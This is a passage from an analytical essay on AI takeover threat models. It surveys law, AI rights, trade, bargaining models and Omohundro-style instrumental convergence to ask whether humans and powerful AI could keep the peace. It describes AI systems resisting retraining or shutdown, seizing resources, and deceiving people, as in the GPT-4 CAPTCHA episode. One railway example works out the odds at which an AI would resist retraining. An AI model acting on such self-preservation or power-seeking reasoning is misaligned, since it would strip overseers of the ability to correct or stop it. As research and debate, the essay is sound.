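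### People choosing the ends

People who wanted a say in what happens would care less about wealth and safety. They would be more attracted to a world in which AI does the work and people decide its purpose.

Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for his work on neural networks, has described how to build this division into a machine. *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence* (2022) proposes a system that uses a model of the world to predict what would follow from each possible action. A separate part scores the predictions, and the system takes the action with the best score. The system learns some of the scoring from experience, but its designers fix the rest, and learning cannot change it. LeCun also argues that intelligence does not bring a desire to dominate. He says humans have that desire because they evolved as a social species, and that engineers have no reason to put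 it into a machine.

How well a fixed goal protects people depends on how well its designers expressed what they wanted. Suppose a hospital sets its AI the goal of a shorter waiting list. The AI could treat more patients or find reasons to take them off the list. A penalty for harm would help, but the AI would still have to learn to recognise harm. This is Wiener's problem of putting the right purpose into a machine, and separating ends from means does not solve it.

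Computer scientist Arvind Narayanan ended his conference keynote, *What will be left for us to work on?* (2026), with a vision of human and AI "co-superintelligence". He believes AI will greatly amplify what people can do, and recommends building agency, taste, judgment and skills that complement AI. He also urges AI researchers to set clear boundaries around their own work, since accepting that AI will do much of it could strengthen the political backlash against AI.

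Narayanan was describing a world in which jobs change radically but still exist. His framework applies only if there is no sharp break, such as AI rapidly improving itself, although he argued that no laboratory achievement would suddenly put everyone out of work. If he is right, people would keep some of the leverage that comes from being needed, so his argument gives little support to the view that peace would survive without that leverage.

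Weston and Foerster (2025) had already used the word "co-superintelligence" in a proposal for AI research, *AI & Human Co-Improvement for Safer Co-Superintelligence*. They recommended building AI that is good at doing research with people, which they considered safer and more achievable than AI that improves itself. People and AI would work together at every stage "from ideation to experimentation", so the AI would help choose the questions as well as run the tests.

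*Artificial symbiotic intelligence* (Bratton, Agüera y Arcas and Manyika, 2026), an essay from the DeepMind Institute, which Google launched in September 2026, describes an even less fixed division between human and AI roles. It suggests that AGI may arrive as a society of agents that can do more together than any single model. People would live within this network and have to learn to govern it. The institute publishes such essays as their authors' own views, not company positions, according to Infobae's *Google lanza el Instituto DeepMind para debatir sobre el futuro* (2026).

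In *Agent networks*, the governance adviser Mark Neely (2026) summarises the essay's claim that performance does not depend directly on whether a human, an AI or a group of both fills a role. That applies equally to the role of choosing aims. Neely agrees about performance but thinks a named person must still be answerable for the whole system. Good performance alone would not ensure this, because a network could work very well with nobody in charge.

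In *Agentic AI and the next intelligence explosion*, Evans, Bratton and Agüera y Arcas (2026) propose designing institutions in which people and AI can cooperate, disagree and govern on a large scale. They presumably do not expect conflict to fade away, since they are planning institutions to manage it.

Choosing goals gives people power only if they can enforce the choice. Every act of the British Parliament needs the monarch's assent, but no monarch has refused it since 1708, and one who tried would probably lose the right. People could keep a similar right to approve an AI's goals long after they had lost the ability to stop it from pursuing others. They could also lose influence over the choice. If a mayor asks for a plan to reduce road deaths, and an AI presents three of the thousand it has considered, the AI has done much of the choosing. To have the final say, the mayor would need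 to be able to find out which plans the AI left out, and to replace the AI if she disagreed.

The division could also be unfair to the AI. In *Against Willing Servitude*, Bales argues that if an AI system matters morally for its own sake, designing it to want to serve would impair its autonomy. He concludes that people have a moral reason not to create such systems, though other reasons could outweigh it. The objection does not apply to machines without moral status, but if some AI systems do have it, one of the most peaceful arrangements available might be wrong to create.

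### Human roles after paid work

In *Deep Utopia* (2024), the philosopher Nick Bostrom asks what people would do in a "solved world", where technology can accomplish almost anything. He points out that they would lose more than their jobs. If a pill kept everyone fit, nobody would need to exercise, and if a robot were better at raising children, parents might wonder whether they should do it themselves. He suggests that people could still enjoy activities for their own sake and take on artificial purposes, as golfers do when they try to get a ball into a hole using only clubs. Some purposes, such as keeping a promise or honouring a family tradition, also require a particular person.

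Bostrom's book makes a good case that people could live well without being useful, which answers one worry about full automation. But it assumes for the sake of argument that people have already solved the problems of AI safety and government, so it gives no reason to expect that they would be secure.

In *Human Life in a Post-AGI World*, a talk at Google DeepMind, the economist Tyler Cowen (2026) expects people to be busy rather than idle because they will have to rebuild every human institution. He says the task will leave them "drenched in meaning" and expects it to take a long time, noting that the United States took 40 years to distribute electricity well. Like Imas, he expects some work to keep its value because a human did it, and he thinks artists and philosophers will put more of themselves into their work as a result. He also thinks people will compete on presence and charisma,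 so he has made about two and a half times as many personal appearances since the release of GPT-4.

Cowen does not predict mass unemployment, so his talk is about a long transition rather than a world without paid work. It is still useful evidence of what an optimist expects people to argue about. He thinks that about two-thirds of a class of well-educated professionals who succeed by following rules could lose their position within 20 to 25 years, and he can imagine political movements that try to slow or stop AI. People rebuilding courts, universities and political parties would have plenty to do, but they would also be deciding who gets to run these institutions, and many of them would be on opposing sides.

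### Whether an AI's goals can be satisfied

The arguments from abundance and from lack of motive both depend on what an AI would do with more resources. A goal is satiable if some finite amount of resources achieves it completely. An AI whose goal is to keep one city's water clean has no further use for resources once it can do that reliably, whereas an AI whose goal is to make as many paperclips as possible can always use more metal.

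Suppose an AI controls 999 of the world's 1,000 units of resources and people control one. If it attacks, it will have all 1,000 if it wins and one if it loses. The table shows the largest risk of defeat worth taking under each of three kinds of goal.

| Value of resources to the AI | Largest risk of defeat worth taking |
|---|---|
| Each unit is worth as much as the last | about 1 in 1,000 |
| Each doubling is worth as much as the last | about 1 in 6,900 |
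| Anything beyond 500 units is worth nothing | none |

The first two goals are insatiable, but an AI with either one would still be cautious, because people have so little left to take. This is the best point in favour of the abundance argument, but the caution comes from the risk of defeat. If the AI were certain to win without losing anything, either insatiable goal would give it a reason to take the last unit, while the satiable goal would not.

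An AI with satiable goals, once satisfied, would have no reason to take what people own or to provide for them. A farmer with her own field would therefore be better protected than a pensioner whose income depends on what the AI produces. The pensioner would need the AI to care about her, or some way to make it support her.

It is also hard to be sure that a goal is satiable in practice. In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom considered an AI that wants exactly one million paperclips. It could make them quickly, but it could never be certain that it had counted correctly, so it might keep using resources to check. An AI with a modest goal could also want a large reserve in case someone interfered. Limiting the goal helps only if the AI also accepts some uncertainty about achieving it.

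Barnett argues that an AI with an insatiable goal, such as acquiring paperclips, need not turn violent. If its abilities were roughly human, it would get more paperclips by buying and making them lawfully than by stealing metal and risking being switched off. His critic replies that an AI could get more paperclips if it could own property, and might get even more if it could also start a pandemic. Both could be right about different systems, since Barnett's example depends on an AI that others can still catch and switch off.

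Nobody has established whether current training methods produce open-ended goals. Developers first train a language model to predict text, then train it further on answers that people or automatic checks score highly. Much of that scoring has an upper limit. Once a program passes its tests, for example, acquiring more computers would not raise the model's score. Training an AI to run a business for as much profit as possible would be more worrying, because profit has no upper limit.

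But limiting the reward does not guarantee a limit on what the system learns to pursue. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022), Lauro Langosco and colleagues trained a program to reach a coin that was always at the right-hand end of a video-game level. When they moved the coin, the program often ran past it to the end of the level. It had learned a goal that fitted its training but was not the one its designers intended. The experiment shows that rewards are an unreliable guide to the goals a system learns, although the goal this program learned was also limited.

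Evidence from language models is more direct but still ambiguous. Ethan Perez and colleagues found in 2022 that larger models more often expressed a wish to acquire resources. Their tests measured what models said, and those models are now several generations old. Roland Pihlakas's *BioBlue* experiments (2025) tested behaviour instead, giving models simple simulated tasks such as keeping a quantity near a target over many steps. The models often did well at first and then drifted into increasing one quantity without limit, even though they appeared to understand the instructions. An AI with an insatiable goal would behave this way, but so would one that had lost track of a long task. To tell the two apart, researchers would have to test whether a model still pursues more when it remembers the target and has something to lose by exceeding it.

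## The case that law and property rights can keep the peace

Law could give even an AI with an insatiable goal a reason to leave people's property alone, if the AI expected to lose more by stealing than it would gain. Human societies already depend on this kind of incentive, which lets a shopkeeper serve paying customers without knowing their goals in life.

The economist Robin Hanson applied the idea to robots in *Prefer Law to Values* (2009). He argued that if robots get what they want mainly through voluntary exchange, people need not care much what robots want. In his view, people should care more about having a law that both sides accept for settling disputes, so that neither turns to "predation or revolution".

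### Retiring among robots

Hanson did not expect people to stay useful. He compared their position, once robots are far more capable, to that of someone choosing a country to retire in. Retirees have few skills to sell, so they mostly need their new neighbours to respect their property. Suppose a woman retires abroad on $500,000 of shares that pay her 4 percent a year. She can count on that $20,000 a year even if nobody there would hire her, as long as her neighbours can't take the shares.

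Hanson thought people could prosper this way for a long time if robots used the same law with people as among themselves. Robots that lent to one another and owned factories would need courts to protect their property. A ruling that let one robot seize the woman's shares could therefore make other robots worry about their own, unless it plainly applied only to humans.

*How do you tell what a superhuman AI's values are?*, a blog post about Hanson's argument, objects that he overlooked a better possibility, an AI that cares about people's pleasure. Two people who each care about their own pleasure gain nothing from sharing that value, and for them law matters more. But people who want an AI to share human values want it to care about *their* pleasure. Trading with the world economy brings large gains, but an economy that wanted above all to please its trading partner would bring far larger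 ones.

Hanson argued that law is easier to achieve. In *Chalmers Reply #2*, he considered the philosopher David Chalmers's ideal of proving that AI systems, and any systems they go on to create, would always have benign values. Hanson thought that even attempting such a proof would require strict control over every later generation. He preferred contracts in which an older generation pays a younger one to preserve particular loyalties, and said that there are many successful examples in history. However, those examples come from human generations, none of which was thousands of times as capable as the one before it.

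### A prisoner's dilemma between people and AI

The law currently treats AI systems only as property. In *AI Rights for Human Safety* (2026), the legal scholar Salib and the philosopher Goldstein propose letting AI systems make contracts, own property and sue, as corporations already can. They defend these rights as a way to protect people, whether or not AI systems can suffer.

Their argument concerns AI systems with three features: goals that conflict with human goals, strategic reasoning and moderate power. Conflicting goals can arise by accident in training, as when the video-game program learned to run past its coin. Strategic reasoning means predicting what others will do and planning around it, which can include deceiving them. During safety testing, GPT-4 tried to get a hired worker to solve a puzzle designed to screen out bots, and pretended to be blind when the worker asked why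 it needed help. Moderate power means people cannot reliably control the system and it cannot reliably defeat them.

Under current law, a company that owns an AI system can delete or retrain it at will. An AI whose goals overlap with the company's by 40 percent is worth much less to the company than one whose goals overlap by 80 percent, so the company has good reason to replace it. The AI has good reason to resist, because it cannot achieve its goals once it is gone. If it did resist, the police and perhaps the army would take the company's side, so the AI would have to plan for a conflict with far more people than just its owner. The company would get most of the benefit of replacing the AI, while everyone else would share the danger.

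Salib and Goldstein call this situation the "state of nature" and model it as a game in which each side chooses whether to attack. For people, attacking includes shutting the AI down, retraining it or taking total control of it. For the AI, it includes anything that would stop people from pursuing their goals. Both sides would aim for permanent victory, because a limited attack would invite retaliation.

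| | People attack | People leave the AI alone |
|---|---|---|
| **AI attacks** | 1,000 each | AI 5,000, people 0 |
| **AI leaves people alone** | AI 0, people 5,000 | 3,000 each |

If people attack, the AI gets 1,000 by attacking and nothing by holding back. If people don't attack, it gets 5,000 by attacking and 3,000 by holding back. Attacking is the AI's dominant strategy because it pays more whatever people do, and the same is true for people. The result is a prisoner's dilemma, in which both sides attack and get 1,000 each, although each would get 3,000 if both held back.

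The conclusion depends on the order of the payoffs. If war were so destructive that a lone attacker got only 2,500, each side would do better to leave a peaceful opponent alone, and attacking would no longer be the dominant strategy. Salib and Goldstein acknowledge that other games might fit, and they chose this one partly because it is the hardest to escape. Their model therefore shows that war could result under plausible assumptions, not that it is likely.

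Criminal penalties would not help in this game, because an AI that already expects people to destroy it has nothing more to lose. An AI is in this position if its owner will delete it as soon as its real goals are discovered. Threats could still deter an AI that has a good chance of staying in service by behaving well, because it would risk losing that chance.

A right not to be deleted might keep the peace, but only under some payoffs. Suppose the right lets people exploit an AI but not destroy it, so that an obedient AI gets 1,500 and people get 3,500. The AI prefers this to mutual attack, which would give it 1,000, and people prefer it to leaving the AI alone, which would give them 3,000. Both can do better because people would have won 5,000 by attacking a peaceful AI, and that is enough to give each side more than its alternative. If people would have won only 3,999, no division could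 do so. The AI would also have reason to doubt the promise, since people would lose whatever it gained from the right.

### How contracts change the game

A contract can make both humans and AIs better off. Suppose an AI agrees to design a vaccine in return for computing time it can use for its own goals. Without a court to enforce the deal, whichever side receives the other's part first can refuse to do its own, so neither side starts. In Salib and Goldstein's example, each side then gets a payoff of 1, instead of the 3 it would get from an honest exchange. If a court can make a cheat pay compensation, cheating yields only 2, so both sides do better by keeping their word.

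People and AI could not secure peace just by signing a contract never to attack each other, because if the AI broke it and won, there might be no court left to hear the case. But small contracts are enforceable, and the prospect of more of them gives each side a reason to keep the other around. If each trade is worth 3 to each side, 1,667 trades bring each side 5,001, which is more than either could get by attacking.

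The other two rights make contracts worth having. An AI gains nothing from a sale if its owner can take the proceeds, so it needs property rights. It also needs the right to sue anyone who deliberately damages it, or a customer could threaten it into accepting bad terms. Salib and Goldstein would withhold rights to privacy, self-improvement and unlimited copying, which could let an AI gain power quickly or in secret. They make no firm recommendation on voting.

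Even with these rights, conflict is still possible. If each side expects the other to attack, attacking still brings 1,000 and holding back brings nothing. Salib and Goldstein therefore recommend granting rights early, before AI systems can threaten anyone. People would then be giving up profits they could have kept, which would make their peaceful intentions more believable.

Salib and Goldstein also cite evidence that trade reduces conflict between people. Saumitra Jha found less religious violence in Indian cities where Hindus and Muslims had a history of trading with each other. In an experiment by Jha and Moses Shayo, Israelis given the chance to trade Israeli and Palestinian shares became more likely to vote for peace. Both studies support the idea that economic ties can reduce hostility, but neither involved a party that could do everything the other could at a fraction of the cost.

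### How much the future has to matter

Game theory gives an exact condition for cooperation between two parties that deal with each other repeatedly. Let *R* be what each party gets from a round of cooperation, *T* what one gets by cheating a cooperative partner, and *P* what the cheat gets in every later round, once the partner stops cooperating. Let *δ* be the weight on the future. A weight of 0.9 makes $100 in the next round worth $90 now. The weight is lower for a party that is impatient or thinks the relationship may soon end.

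Cooperating forever is worth *R / (1 − δ)*. Cheating now and facing punishment ever after is worth *T + δP / (1 − δ)*. Cooperation is at least as good when

*δ ≥ (T − R) / (T − P)*.

With *T* = 10, *R* = 6 and *P* = 2, the weight must be at least 0.5, so even a fairly impatient party would cooperate. If people become less useful and the gains from trade shrink until *R* = 2.5, the weight must be at least 0.94. Both sides would still benefit from trade, but the benefit might be too small to keep the peace.

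If future trades are discounted too heavily, no number of them is enough to match the gain from attacking. Salib and Goldstein leave discounting out of their count of 1,667 trades and suggest that including it would generally just require more trades. But if each trade is given 0.999 times the weight of the one before, an endless series of trades worth 3 each is worth only 3,000 today. The weight would have to be about 0.9994 for the series to match the 5,000 from attacking. That threshold is easier to meet if trade is frequent. With a weight of 0.95 per year, an endless income is worth 20 times its annual amount, so 84 trades a year would be enough.

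Peace also requires that neither side know when trade will end. Even an AI that did not discount future gains would do better to attack once it expected fewer than 1,667 further trades. People who saw that point coming could not rely on its promise to keep the peace.

A more serious limitation is that the formula assumes the victim survives to retaliate. People who had lost everything could not punish the AI, so its future payoff would depend on how much it could earn from what it had taken, rather than on *P*. Suppose it earns 6 a round by trading with people and would earn 7 a round by running their land and power stations itself. Then no weight on the future would keep the peace, and a patient AI would have more reason to attack than an impatient one. Salib and Goldstein's game avoids this result by fixing the value of victory at 5,000 while letting the gains from trade grow without limit.

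### AI systems that outgrow the arrangement

Salib and Goldstein set aside AI systems so powerful that they need nothing from people and risk nothing by attacking them. If the first candidates for rights are that powerful, they write, "We are dead either way." Like Smith, they also make an exception for energy, conceding that an AI short of it would gain by taking the power supply. They expect both problems to arise later than many people think. Comparative advantage could keep trade worthwhile even for a very capable AI, and an attack would be worthwhile only if the AI could win with almost no losses, even if people destroyed their own resources rather than surrender them.

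In one of their examples, war would destroy 20 percent of all resources and each side has an even chance of winning, so each can expect 40 percent from fighting. Both would prefer a peaceful division that gives each side more than that. But as Barnett's critic pointed out, the most that people can get from a settlement shrinks as the AI stands to lose less from war. If people still legally owned half of everything, the AI would gain a great deal by overturning the law.

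To ensure that AI systems would have much to lose in a war, Salib and Goldstein suggest an imperfect off switch, or a system that would cripple the production of advanced AI chips in an emergency. People could live without those chips more easily than AI systems could. Such measures might work, but they would protect people through leverage, which would deter an AI whether or not it had legal rights.

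Rights could also help an AI reach the point where it no longer needs them. A moderately powerful AI might earn money, buy computing power and influence, and attack once people had no chance of winning. Salib and Goldstein reply that without rights their model predicts conflict straight away, so in the worst case rights delay it. They accept that the delay could leave people worse off, because people might have won the earlier conflict.

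Whether the delay is worth it depends on how likely an early war would be without rights. Suppose people would lose an early war half the time and a later one every time. If war is certain without rights, people have a 50 percent chance of losing everything, and granting rights is safer as long as the chance that AI outgrows the arrangement is below 50 percent. If the chance of war without rights is only 20 percent, their risk is 10 percent, and granting rights is safer only if the chance that AI outgrows the arrangement is below 10 percent. The case for rights is therefore strongest for people who think conflict is nearly inevitable without them.

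Salib and Goldstein would give AI systems duties as well as rights. The law could forbid them to improve themselves without human oversight, to buy weapons or to invest in political influence, and could require them to disclose how they use their computing power. Penalties would depend on how much a violation helped an AI become ungovernable, even if the violation had harmed nobody yet. Fines could deter an AI that had property to lose. But these duties would protect people only if someone could detect violations and collect the fines.

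### Who enforces the law

A court order has no effect until someone carries it out. If a court fines an AI $1 million, a bank has to transfer the money. If the AI refuses to pay, someone may have to cut off its computing power. Salib and Goldstein observe that even with contract rights, neither side can credibly promise not to capture or destroy the institutions that enforce contracts.

They answer the claim that law would simply follow power by arguing that law coordinates millions of people who cannot negotiate a new arrangement in the middle of a crisis. Judges, police officers and soldiers mostly enforce the existing rules because each expects the others to do the same. This describes human officials well, and their habit of enforcing the rules would protect people for as long as those officials had the means to act. If AI systems ran the banks, data centres and police, the AI systems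 would need to have the same habit.

In the hamburger example, only the fear of a penalty made seizure less attractive than trade, and an AI that controlled the courts and police would have no penalty to fear. *Might law save us from uncaring AI* starts from the same comparison, but its author had come to take more seriously the idea that law could restrain a far more powerful AI, after earlier doubting it.

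Enforcers can also keep stealing even when it makes their own society poorer. Salib and Goldstein cite the Portuguese Inquisition, which singled out wealthy merchants of Jewish descent and confiscated their property. Foreign merchants became reluctant to do business with the Portuguese because they could not collect debts from people the Inquisition had imprisoned. Portugal lost much of its commercial class, but the Inquisition continued because it used the property it confiscated to find more victims.

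Mohseni treats Hanson's view as one version of the hope that people can stay safe whatever AI cares about, and argues that this hope fails once people lack leverage. Even if that is right, law could still play a smaller role. If the systems that enforce the law were reliably loyal to it, other AI systems could want almost anything and still have reason to respect people's property. Law could then reduce the number of AI systems people need to trust, but not to zero.

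### Treaties with Native American nations

Relations between Native Americans and European settlers are a test of whether trade and law can keep the peace while one side grows much stronger. The two sides traded extensively. Native hunters exchanged furs and deerskins for cloth, metal tools and guns, and in the early 1700s South Carolina typically exported about 50,000 deerskins a year. In 1621, the Wampanoag leader Massasoit made a treaty with the Plymouth colonists, who were few and badly needed help. The peace lasted more than 50 years, until war broke out in 1675 between his son Metacom and the colonists, who by then outnumbered the region's Native people and wanted more land.

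Trade itself could lead to the loss of land. In 1803, President Thomas Jefferson wrote privately that he would be glad to see influential Native Americans run up debts at government trading posts, because they would then give up land to pay what they owed.

The Cherokee did much of what an advocate of law would recommend. They had a 1791 treaty in which the United States guaranteed their remaining land, and they adopted a written constitution in 1827. Georgia then claimed authority over their territory and barred them from testifying against white people in its courts. In *Worcester v. Georgia* (1832), the Supreme Court held that Georgia's laws had no force there, but Georgia resisted the ruling and President Andrew Jackson kept pressing for the Cherokee's removal. In 1838, soldiers began forcing about 16,000 Cherokee to move west, and by a common estimate 4,000 died.

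Throughout this period, American courts protected settlers' property from other settlers. In *Johnson v. M'Intosh* (1823), the Supreme Court ruled that Native nations had a right to occupy their land but could not sell it to private buyers. By putting Native land in a separate legal category, the United States could take it without making settlers feel less secure about their own. Settlers and Native nations therefore did not live under the same law, as Hanson's condition requires, and Native nations lacked the power to insist on it.

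The treaties still had some value, however. In 1974, a federal judge ruled that treaties from the 1850s entitled tribes in Washington State to up to half the harvestable fish in their traditional fishing areas. In 1980, the Supreme Court upheld an award of more than $100 million to the Sioux for the Black Hills, which the United States had taken in 1877 despite a treaty signed nine years earlier. The Sioux have refused the money because they want the land. In both cases, American courts enforced promises to a much weaker party, but more than a century late.

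The comparison with AI is imperfect. Epidemics killed a large part of the Native population, and settlers wanted the land Native nations lived on, whereas an AI might care more about chips and electricity. Humans would also start in a stronger position, because they already run the courts, banks and police forces, while Native nations never controlled the American government. Humans could lose that advantage without any change in the law if they handed enforcement to AI systems whose loyalty they could not check.

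## The case that conflict over power outlasts any division of tasks

Writers who expect lasting conflict think most capable AI systems would have a reason to take control of courts, banks and police from people. Without that reason, people's control would be fairly safe, but these writers think a good division of work would not remove the reason. People and AI could still dispute who has the final say, as a surgeon and a hospital owner could, except that AI would keep getting stronger.

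### Why most goals give an AI a reason to seek power

Suppose a railway company gives an AI the goal of running as many trains on time as possible. People drive the trains, the AI writes the timetable, and nobody disputes this arrangement. The government then decides that punctuality costs too much and plans to retrain the AI to save money. If 95 percent of trains run on time now and only 85 percent would after retraining, the AI's current goal gives it a reason to resist the change. The same goal gives it reasons to avoid being switched off and to seek more track and computing power.

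Omohundro (2007), in *The Basic AI Drives*, argued that this pattern is general. He expected sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design to improve themselves, acquire resources, and protect themselves and their goals from interference. He called these tendencies drives because they would appear "unless explicitly counteracted", and he concluded that a harmless goal is not enough to make a system harmless. Nick Bostrom gave the idea its usual name, instrumental convergence, in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012). He argued that agents with very different final goals will tend to pursue many of the same intermediate ones, because staying in operation and having resources help with almost any goal. He also argued that nearly any level of intelligence can be combined with nearly any final goal, so people cannot assume that a more intelligent AI will be kinder.

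Alexander Turner and colleagues proved a mathematical version of this argument in *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* (2021). In a much simplified case, an agent can accept being shut down, which leads to one outcome, or stay on and choose among nine others. If its goal is equally likely to rank any of the ten outcomes first, staying on is the better choice nine times out of ten. The theorem applies to agents that pursue their goals perfectly, and it doesn't account for which goals developers would choose. A company that trains its AI to stop when asked is deliberately trying to produce an agent that favors shutdown in that situation.

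Instrumental convergence therefore describes a default that good design might overcome. It gives an AI a reason to seek power, but the risks may outweigh that reason. If the railway AI resisted retraining and lost, the government might scrap it and go back to a manual timetable, with only 60 percent of trains on time. Resisting would then serve the AI's goal only if its chance of success was above about 71 percent. The AI should accept retraining if its chance is 20 percent, but resist once its chance reaches 90 percent, even though its goal hasn't changed. Years of good behaviour by a weak AI are therefore poor evidence of what it would do once it was strong.

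### When trade is enough

An AI with reasons to acquire resources might still leave people a generous share if it needed their help. Mohseni's model shows how dependent on them it would have to be. The preprint has not been peer reviewed, but anyone can check its main results with a calculator.

In Mohseni's model, people and an AI divide one unit of resources. If people get a share *x*, their payoff is

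*1 − e^(−sx)*,

where *s* is how productive resources are in human hands. Each extra bit of resources adds less to this payoff than the one before. Before AI, people had everything and *s* was 1, so their payoff was 1 − *e*^(−1), or about 0.632. This is their no-interaction baseline. If AI makes resources five times as productive for people, they can match their old life with a fifth of the total, because 5 × 0.2 is again 1. In general they need a share of *1/s*.

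The AI gets the remaining *1 − x*. Its capability, *κ*, is how much of its goal it achieves per unit of resources with support from human labour, institutions and infrastructure. Maintaining that support takes some minimum share, say 0.05. The AI's independence, *θ*, is the fraction of its output that remains if people get less than that.

An AI with a capability of 10 and an independence of 0.5 that cares nothing for people would produce 5 by seizing all resources and working alone. If it left people a share of 0.2, it would have less to work with but would work at full productivity, and would produce 8. It would give up as much as half of all resources before working alone became the better choice. The table shows how that limit falls as independence rises.

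| Independence (*θ*) | AI's output alone | Largest share it would leave people | People's payoff at that share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 5 | 0.5 | 0.918 |
| 0.8 | 8 | 0.2 | 0.632 |
| 0.9 | 9 | 0.1 | 0.393 |
| 1 | 10 | 0 | 0 |

Trade can leave both sides better off only while *θ* is below *1 − 1/s*, which here is 0.8. The limit would be lower if keeping human labour and institutions running took more than a fifth of all resources. Capability does not affect the limit. If *κ* were 1,000, every output in the table would be a hundred times as large, and each comparison would come out the same way. An AI's reason to pay people therefore depends on whether it needs them for work such as mining copper and mending power lines, not on how capable it is.

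The result also shows how people can end up worse off even if the argument from comparative advantage is correct. As long as human help adds anything to what the AI can do, *θ* is below 1 and some trade is worthwhile. When *θ* is 0.9, the AI would be willing to leave people a share of 0.07 in return for their work, but they would need almost three times that to live as well as they did before AI.

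### Why a bargain guarantees so little

People may not get a good deal even when one exists. Bargaining guarantees them only what they would have if no deal were reached, which can be worse than what they would have had without any interaction, as it was for the surgeon.

Suppose the AI would produce nothing without people, so that *θ* is 0. Suppose also that a failure to agree would leave people with 0.316, half of their old payoff, perhaps because the AI outbid them for land and energy. A share of about 0.076 is enough to give people 0.316, and both they and the AI would prefer any share above that to no agreement. An AI that was faster, more patient or better at sticking to a position might hold out for a deal that gives people a share very close to that minimum. People would accept it and, by this measure, end up half as well off as before AI, even though the AI would produce nothing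 without them.

Mohseni also follows one illustrative path on which capability, independence and bargaining power increase together, with *s* fixed at 3. Trade could have kept people above their baseline until independence reached 0.67, but it stopped doing so at about 0.34 because the AI's growing bargaining power had pushed people's share too low. Mohseni chose the values behind these numbers, so the path doesn't predict dates. It does show that people could end up worse off well before an AI was able to manage without them.

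People have another kind of leverage if they can damage the AI when talks fail. Mohseni measures this damage as a fraction, *γ*, of the AI's maximum output. An AI that does not care about people will leave them above their baseline only if *(1 − θ) + γ* is greater than the share they need. If the AI's independence, *θ*, is 0.9, its dependence on people contributes only 0.1. If people could also destroy 15 percent of its maximum output, the total would be 0.25, which is more than the 0.2 they need.

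But a fixed amount of damage matters less to a more productive AI. Destroying 3 units of output would eliminate almost a third of the potential of an AI with a capability of 10, but only 3 percent of the potential of one with a capability of 100. To keep this kind of leverage, people would have to become more dangerous to AI as fast as AI became more productive. Mohseni does not call a peace mutualism if it rests only on such threats, because the AI would be better off if people did not exist. Such a peace might still be worth having. The United States and the Soviet Union avoided direct war for four decades with little more than threats to restrain them.

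Mohseni accepts that if the AI left people alone when talks failed, as Barnett hoped, people would be no worse off than before AI, although the mutualism would be over.

### How much an AI would have to care

Once an AI is fully independent and people cannot hurt it, only its concern for them can keep them above their baseline. Mohseni represents that concern as a number *α* between 0 and 1. The AI puts a weight of *α* on people's payoff and *1 − α* on its own goal.

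Leaving people a share of 0.2 costs the AI *0.2κ* of its own goal and gives them a payoff of 0.632. The AI will think this worth doing only if *0.632α* is at least *0.2κ(1 − α)*, or, rearranged,

*α ≥ 0.2κ / (0.2κ + 0.632)*.

However well people bargain, the AI's alignment must be at least 0.76 at a capability of 10, 0.97 at 100, and 0.997 at 1,000. If the AI has all the bargaining power, the minimum rises to 0.84 at a capability of 10 and 0.98 at 100.

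A single figure such as 0.97 means very little because it depends on the units used for the two payoffs. Mohseni acknowledges this and bases the argument on the trend. In any fixed units, the required alignment approaches 1 if the AI keeps finding more valuable uses for resources while people's use of them stays the same.

That condition could fail. If human productivity rises as fast as capability, so that *s* goes from 5 to 50 while *κ* goes from 10 to 100, people need a share of only 0.02. The AI still gives up 2 units of output by leaving them that share, and the required alignment stays at 0.76. Human productivity probably could not keep pace with capability forever, because people will always need some land and energy.

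Mohseni's calculation also assumes that the AI cares about people's actual welfare. Training might instead produce an AI that cares about something measurable, such as reported satisfaction. If an AI has an alignment of 0.9 but what it cares about changes only 30 percent as much as people's real payoff, it will bargain exactly like an AI with an alignment of 0.73 that cares about the real payoff. At a capability of 10, this drop takes it from safely above the requirement to just below it.

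All of this concerns resources, and an AI with modest wants might have plenty to spare. But many people also want to be able to correct an AI that is doing something they dislike. Mohseni models this by supposing that people put a weight *c* on control, that people in full control would correct the AI with probability *ρ*, and that the AI's goal is worth at most some fixed amount to it. If no increase in consumption could make up for losing all control, and the AI has all the bargaining power, people end up above their baseline only if

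*α ≥ ρg / (ρg + c)*,

where *g* is the value the AI gets from its goal under the agreement. With *g* at 1 and *c* at 0.4, an AI that people would correct a fifth of the time needs an alignment of 0.33. If they would correct it four-fifths of the time, it needs 0.67.

This requirement doesn't grow as an AI becomes more capable, and it applies even to an AI that has all the resources it could want. It is the model's most direct argument that conflict over power can outlast every dispute about work or wealth. It also complicates safety, because the more effective human oversight becomes, the more an AI must care about people before it will accept that oversight.

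### Promises that a growing power cannot keep

People who saw their leverage shrinking might try to settle terms while they were still strong. Political scientists have studied this kind of bargaining between states, where a rising power and a declining one often cannot make a deal that both would like.

In Salib and Goldstein's example of a costly war, both sides would have preferred a peaceful division. Fearon argued in *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995) that such a division exists under very broad conditions, so to explain war, we have to explain why the two sides fail to agree on it. One reason he gave is that they may be unable to trust each other to keep to it.

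Suppose people and an AI dispute a prize of 100 in each of two periods. Each side would lose 10 by fighting a war, and whoever wins a war in the first period takes both prizes. People's chance of winning is 0.7 now but will be only 0.2 later, because the AI is improving. If they fight now, they can expect 0.7 × 200 − 10, or 130. If they keep the peace, the AI can give them at most the whole first prize now. In the second period it needs to concede only what they could expect from fighting then, which is 0.2 × 100 − 10, or 10, so peace gives them at most 110 in total.

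| | People | AI |
|---|---|---|
| War in the first period | 130 | 50 |
| Peace, with the AI later conceding only the minimum | at most 110 | at least 90 |
| A binding split of both prizes | 140 | 60 |

People do better by fighting, even though a split of 140 to 60 would leave both sides better off than war. The AI would gladly promise that split today, but people could not rely on it to keep the promise in the second period, when they would have no good way to punish it. Neither side in this example has misjudged the other, and neither likes war for its own sake. Fearon stresses that the declining side attacks because it fears the peace it would have to accept, not because it fears that its rival will attack later.

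The result depends partly on how hard the AI bargains in the second period. It could then get 70 from a war, so it might credibly leave people as much as 30. Peace would then be worth 130 to them, the same as fighting. *War as a Commitment Problem* (Powell, 2006) uses this more generous limit to derive a general test. War follows when the shift in power between one period and the next is larger than what the two sides would save by not fighting. In the example, the payoff the AI can secure by force rises by 20, from 50 to 70, and war would destroy 20, so the two amounts are equal. If people's later chance of winning were 0.1 instead of 0.2, no promise the AI could keep would be enough to prevent war.

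A limit on the AI's growth could serve the same purpose as a binding promise. If people's chance of winning fell only to 0.5, the AI would have to concede at least 40 in the second period. Peace could then be worth 140 to people and 60 to the AI, which is better for both than war. Fearon notes that a rising state can therefore have an interest in giving away some of its new strength. An AI in this position should have the same interest in a limit, provided the AI could not later remove it.

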